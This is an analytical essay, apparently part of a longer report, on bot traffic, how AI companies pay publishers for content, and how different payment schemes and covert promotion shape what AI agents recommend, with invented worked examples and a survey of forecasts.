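People who sell these products often say that bots now outnumber humans online, but most bots aren't agents choosing something for a user. Their claim comes from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than 20% of the web and sells tools for controlling bots. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold in 2026, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human, a category that includes every kind of bot.

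The underlying measure is also narrower than "internet traffic". Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of web page requests in June to bots, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this leaves out video, games and mobile apps. The French technology group Thales puts the bot share at 53% and says bots overtook humans in 2023. There is no standard method for measuring bot traffic, and no company sees the whole web.

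Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, and over 36% came from crawlers with several purposes. PPC Land's *Cloudflare stops charging AI per crawl and starts paying per answer* (2026) gives similar figures, 50.6% for training and 10.7% for search. It describes them as shares of all traffic, but they must be shares of crawler traffic, because they add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% it gives for all bots. The article also cites Cloudflare data in which fetches made at a user's request were only 2% of AI bot activity in September 2025. The security company HUMAN Security reported in 2026 that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, presumably from a very small base.

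An advertiser that pays per thousand bot visits could be paying mostly for repeat visits and training crawlers. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* says that Cloudflare's data suggest over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Schmalbach found that TIME's system gave each request a new impression number, even when he fetched the same page twice. A training crawl may still have some value, since the text could enter a future model's memory, but it won't influence a purchase today.

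### What AI companies pay for

The largest known payments are flat licence fees. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth $250 million over five years. It is among the 99 deals logged by Rob Kelly, a former manager of a content licensing business, in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals licensed content for training. Kelly now counts training as the emphasis in 40–50% of deals and says payment for content used in answers is catching up.

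In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that let sites charge crawlers a set price for each page. A crawler that hadn't paid received a request for payment instead of the page. A year later Cloudflare called crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it thousands of times, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is now testing payment based on use with two search companies, neither of which has published prices. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com lets agents buy single pieces of premium content.

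In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL, which licenses its members' content as a bundle. The collective had over 3,000 media brands at launch (Seyfferth, 2026, *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*). Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use the content in Scout, its AI search engine. The fee is tied to revenue, but the collective won't disclose the amount (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The payout rules, which Deck (2026) quotes in a Nieman Lab item with the same title as Guaglione's, take into account how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less when an AI product uses its page only to check a fact.

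The large platforms are building their own schemes. Microsoft announced a marketplace for licensed content in February 2026 (*Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web*). Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been quietly expanding a "pay-per-value" programme and that some critics are sceptical.

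Prices for the alternatives to a licence are easier to find. TollBit (2026), which sells a paywall for bots, says that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots* that the AI company DeepSeek set a price of $0.75 per 1,000 web searches by agents from 31 October 2026. If an AI company can get the same facts by scraping for about two cents a page, a publisher will struggle to charge much more.

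### What each way of paying rewards

Suppose a headphone review site can spend its month on one of four kinds of content. The numbers are invented.

| Content | Cost | Crawls | Citations | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands of price pages that change daily | $300 | 200,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Short fact sheets from its own tests | $600 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Buying guides | $500 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
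| Reprinted press releases | $50 | 2,000 | 100 | 5 |

An AI company could pay the site 1 cent per crawl, 25 cents per citation, $5 per sale, or a flat $1,000 a month. The site's profit would then be:

| Content | Per crawl | Per citation | Per sale | Flat licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price pages | **$1,700** | −$250 | −$200 | $700 |
| Fact sheets | −$500 | **$1,400** | −$400 | $400 |
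| Buying guides | −$450 | $250 | **$1,500** | $500 |
| Press releases | −$30 | −$25 | −$25 | **$950** |

Payment per crawl encourages sites to publish many pages and keep changing them. Cloudflare's plan to tell crawlers which pages have changed would save crawlers some visits, but a site could get around it by making trivial edits.

Payment per citation favours the fact sheets, which may be the best result for readers in this example. It also rewards any GEO technique that raises citations without improving the facts. Ceramic's publishers will see which queries lead to their pages, which snippets appear and how they rank. This feedback will help honest publishers find gaps in their coverage, but optimisers need the same kind of information to learn a selection policy.

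The calculation is different again for a collective, because its members share one pool of money. If a pool of $1 million covers 10 million citations, each citation is worth 10 cents. If every member doubles its citations through GEO, each citation is worth 5 cents, so the members earn the same as before but have paid for the rewriting. A member that doesn't rewrite its content when the others do loses half its income. The camera makers face the same trap, but the collective's pool can grow if better content brings Yahoo more revenue.

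Payment per sale rewards whatever leads to a sale, so a review site paid this way has less reason to tell readers to keep their old headphones. Yelp's deal with OpenAI is similar. A button in the answer lets a user request a quote from a plumber, which gives Yelp a customer lead.

The flat licence gives the site no reason to do more than the minimum until renewal. Suppose the AI company renews only if the site has been publishing its own tests, and a site without a licence earns nothing. With a one-year contract, a site that reprints press releases earns $11,400 before it loses the licence. The fact sheets earn $400 a month, so they take about two and a half years to overtake that total. With a five-year contract, they take almost twelve years. Short contracts therefore protect quality better, though they also make it riskier for a publisher to hire staff.

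### Covert sellers and open ones

Wen and colleagues argue that hidden promotion in AI answers creates *adverse selection*, in which worse sellers drive out better ones. The economist George Akerlof described this in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. In AI answers, a firm that hides its promotion in reviews and forum posts can do better than one that pays for a labelled place, and other firms learn to hide theirs too.

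Suppose a headphone maker can spend $1,000 on text labelled as advertising, which brings 80 sales, or on covert posts, which bring 100. At $20 profit per sale, the labelled text nets $600 and the covert posts net $1,000. If getting caught costs the maker $5,000, covert posts earn less on average than labelled text once the chance of getting caught exceeds 8%. But if agents block labelled advertisements, the maker loses the $1,000 it spends on them, and covert posts are the worse choice only if that chance exceeds 40%. By blocking TIME's labelled text, Perplexity may have made covert promotion more attractive, unless it is equally good at catching unlabelled posts.

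Wen and colleagues offer no measurements of how covert and open sellers fare, so their argument is a prediction, though it fits what GEO vendors already sell. They propose labeling answers that cite a page with clear commercial signs, such as an affiliate link or sponsorship markup. Honest publishers supply most of those signs themselves, so labels alone would add to their disadvantage. They therefore also want platforms to demote covert promoters, which requires finding them.

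Labels could also become too common to be useful. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, describes a study in which about a quarter of the pages cited by three AI services carried a commercial disclosure, and 86% of answers cited at least one such page. He thinks an agent's loyalty to its user matters more, and that a capable AI can probably weigh a source's commercial motives itself. That seems too trusting, given how much an unsupported endorsement raised a product's appeal to shopping agents. A label could mark the specific claim that came from a paid source rather than the whole answer, which would leave most of the answer unmarked.

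The law covers paid content on web pages better than in AI agents' answers. US rules require clear labels on paid advertisements, and guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require sites to disclose affiliate links. It is less clear what an AI company must do when its agent reads such a disclosure, and Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend the rules to answers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, but Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) describes it as concerned with developers who alter outputs to comply with state laws. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, mainly concern whether people know that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content, not who paid for a claim.

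### Forecasts and how they stand

Most forecasts for this market come from companies that would profit if they came true.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) repeats an April 2024 prediction, linked to the advisory firm Gartner, that people would delegate up to 25% of searches to AI agents by 2026. The words "up to" make this prediction almost impossible to disprove. The search business hasn't collapsed. Google's search advertising revenue grew 17% in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.3 billion, according to PPC Land's *Bots overtake humans* (2026).

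Websites are losing visits from search. The best evidence is an experiment, described by PPC Land, by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, two researchers with no product to sell. They used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from a random group of users. On searches where a summary would have appeared, these users clicked through to outside websites 0.62 times per search, compared with 0.37 for those who saw summaries, so the summaries cut clicks by about 40%. Satisfaction was the same in both groups. Summaries appeared on about 41% of searches, so the loss across all searches would be about 16% if people would otherwise click equally often on searches with and without summaries.

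In March 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bot traffic would exceed human traffic on the web by the end of 2027. By Cloudflare's count, it did so in June 2026.

**Shopping.** *Rewiring Advertising*, by McKinsey, which advises companies on preparing for such changes, expects AI agents to mediate more than $3 trillion of consumer commerce by 2030. Today's agent economy is far smaller, though estimates vary. The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents could plausibly do about $20 trillion of work and now do 1% of it, or $200 billion. The startup Forsy estimates the economic value of agents at $36 billion a year. PitchBook's $200 billion includes more than shopping, but even the whole amount would have to grow fifteenfold to reach McKinsey's figure. PitchBook's analyst Rudy Yang says that agents can't participate fully in the economy until someone solves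 payments and liability.

In April 2026 the RSL collective, which Yahoo later joined, called payment for AI use a $100 billion opportunity for publishers. The collective is a non-profit but keeps a percentage of what it collects, as WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) explains. Mather Economics, which sells analytics to publishers, estimated in November that collective licensing could bring them 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. At those shares, AI companies would have to earn about $290–670 billion a year for publishers to receive $100 billion a year. So far the collective has announced one customer and no payout figures.

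### Four possible courses

The market could develop in at least four ways, and may well develop differently for different subjects. The signs described below are reported facts, but the outcomes they point to are inferences.

**An open contest** would continue if agents could still read most of the web for free and producers earned their money from being chosen. This requires scraping to stay cheaper than licensing. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites an estimate that reselling scraped content is already a market of about $1 billion, with little of the money reaching newsrooms. AI scraping rose 20% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, despite licensing deals and blocking, according to TollBit data reported by Digiday. Subjects with many interchangeable pages seem most likely to stay open, because an agent that loses access to one enchilada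 recipe can use another.

**Licensed enclosures** would form if publishers could keep out agents that don't pay, so that agents read mainly from publishers under contract. This requires effective blocking and courts that allow less use of copyrighted work in answers than in training. In a lawsuit by The New York Times, the US Justice Department argued that training on publishers' content is fair use, but conceded that an output reconstructing a copyrighted work may not be. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training and agent crawlers from pages with ads on sites new to its network. Google is a major obstacle to blocking because it uses one crawler for both search and AI, and a publisher can't easily refuse one without the other.

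Enclosures could reduce competition between publishers, since an agent with few licensed sources may not need a shortlist, but they could also shut out newcomers. Travers says licensing leaves out more than 90% of publishers, though he sells the alternative to licensing. A collective open to small publishers would reduce that problem, and more customers like Yahoo would be the clearest early sign of this.

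**Paid placement with labels** already has the most money behind it. When OpenAI announced advertisements for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). Amazon has charged advertisers per click for sponsored prompts in its shopping assistant since March. It says that shoppers who click one are 48% more likely to buy, though those shoppers may already have been keener to buy.

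Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* examined 3,697 ChatGPT advertisements and found that the advertiser appeared in the answer itself only 5.4% of the time. This is modest evidence that payment doesn't buy a recommendation, though it doesn't show how often those brands would have appeared without advertising. Pressure to earn more could weaken the separation between advertisements and answers. A rising overlap between advertisers and recommended brands would be a warning sign, and outside researchers could track it. AI companies that sell their own advertisements have little reason to carry TIME's, so publishers may get only a small part of this business.

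**Verified data feeds** would replace some persuasive pages with facts sent directly to agents, such as prices, stock levels and battery test results. They need an independent party to check the facts and a penalty for false ones. Of the possible developments, this one has the weakest evidence. Companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have built interfaces for agents, and Cloudflare plans to combine sites' reports of their updates with its own observations. That could catch false claims that a page is new, but not false claims about a battery. TIME's advertisements are "brand-verified", meaning the seller approved them.

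Like the experimental reward for verifiable content, a checked feed would make plain facts worth more to a producer than polish. It would work much better for a headphone's weight and price than for its sound. Agents would still depend on reviewers to judge the sound, and sellers would still have reason to influence those reviewers.
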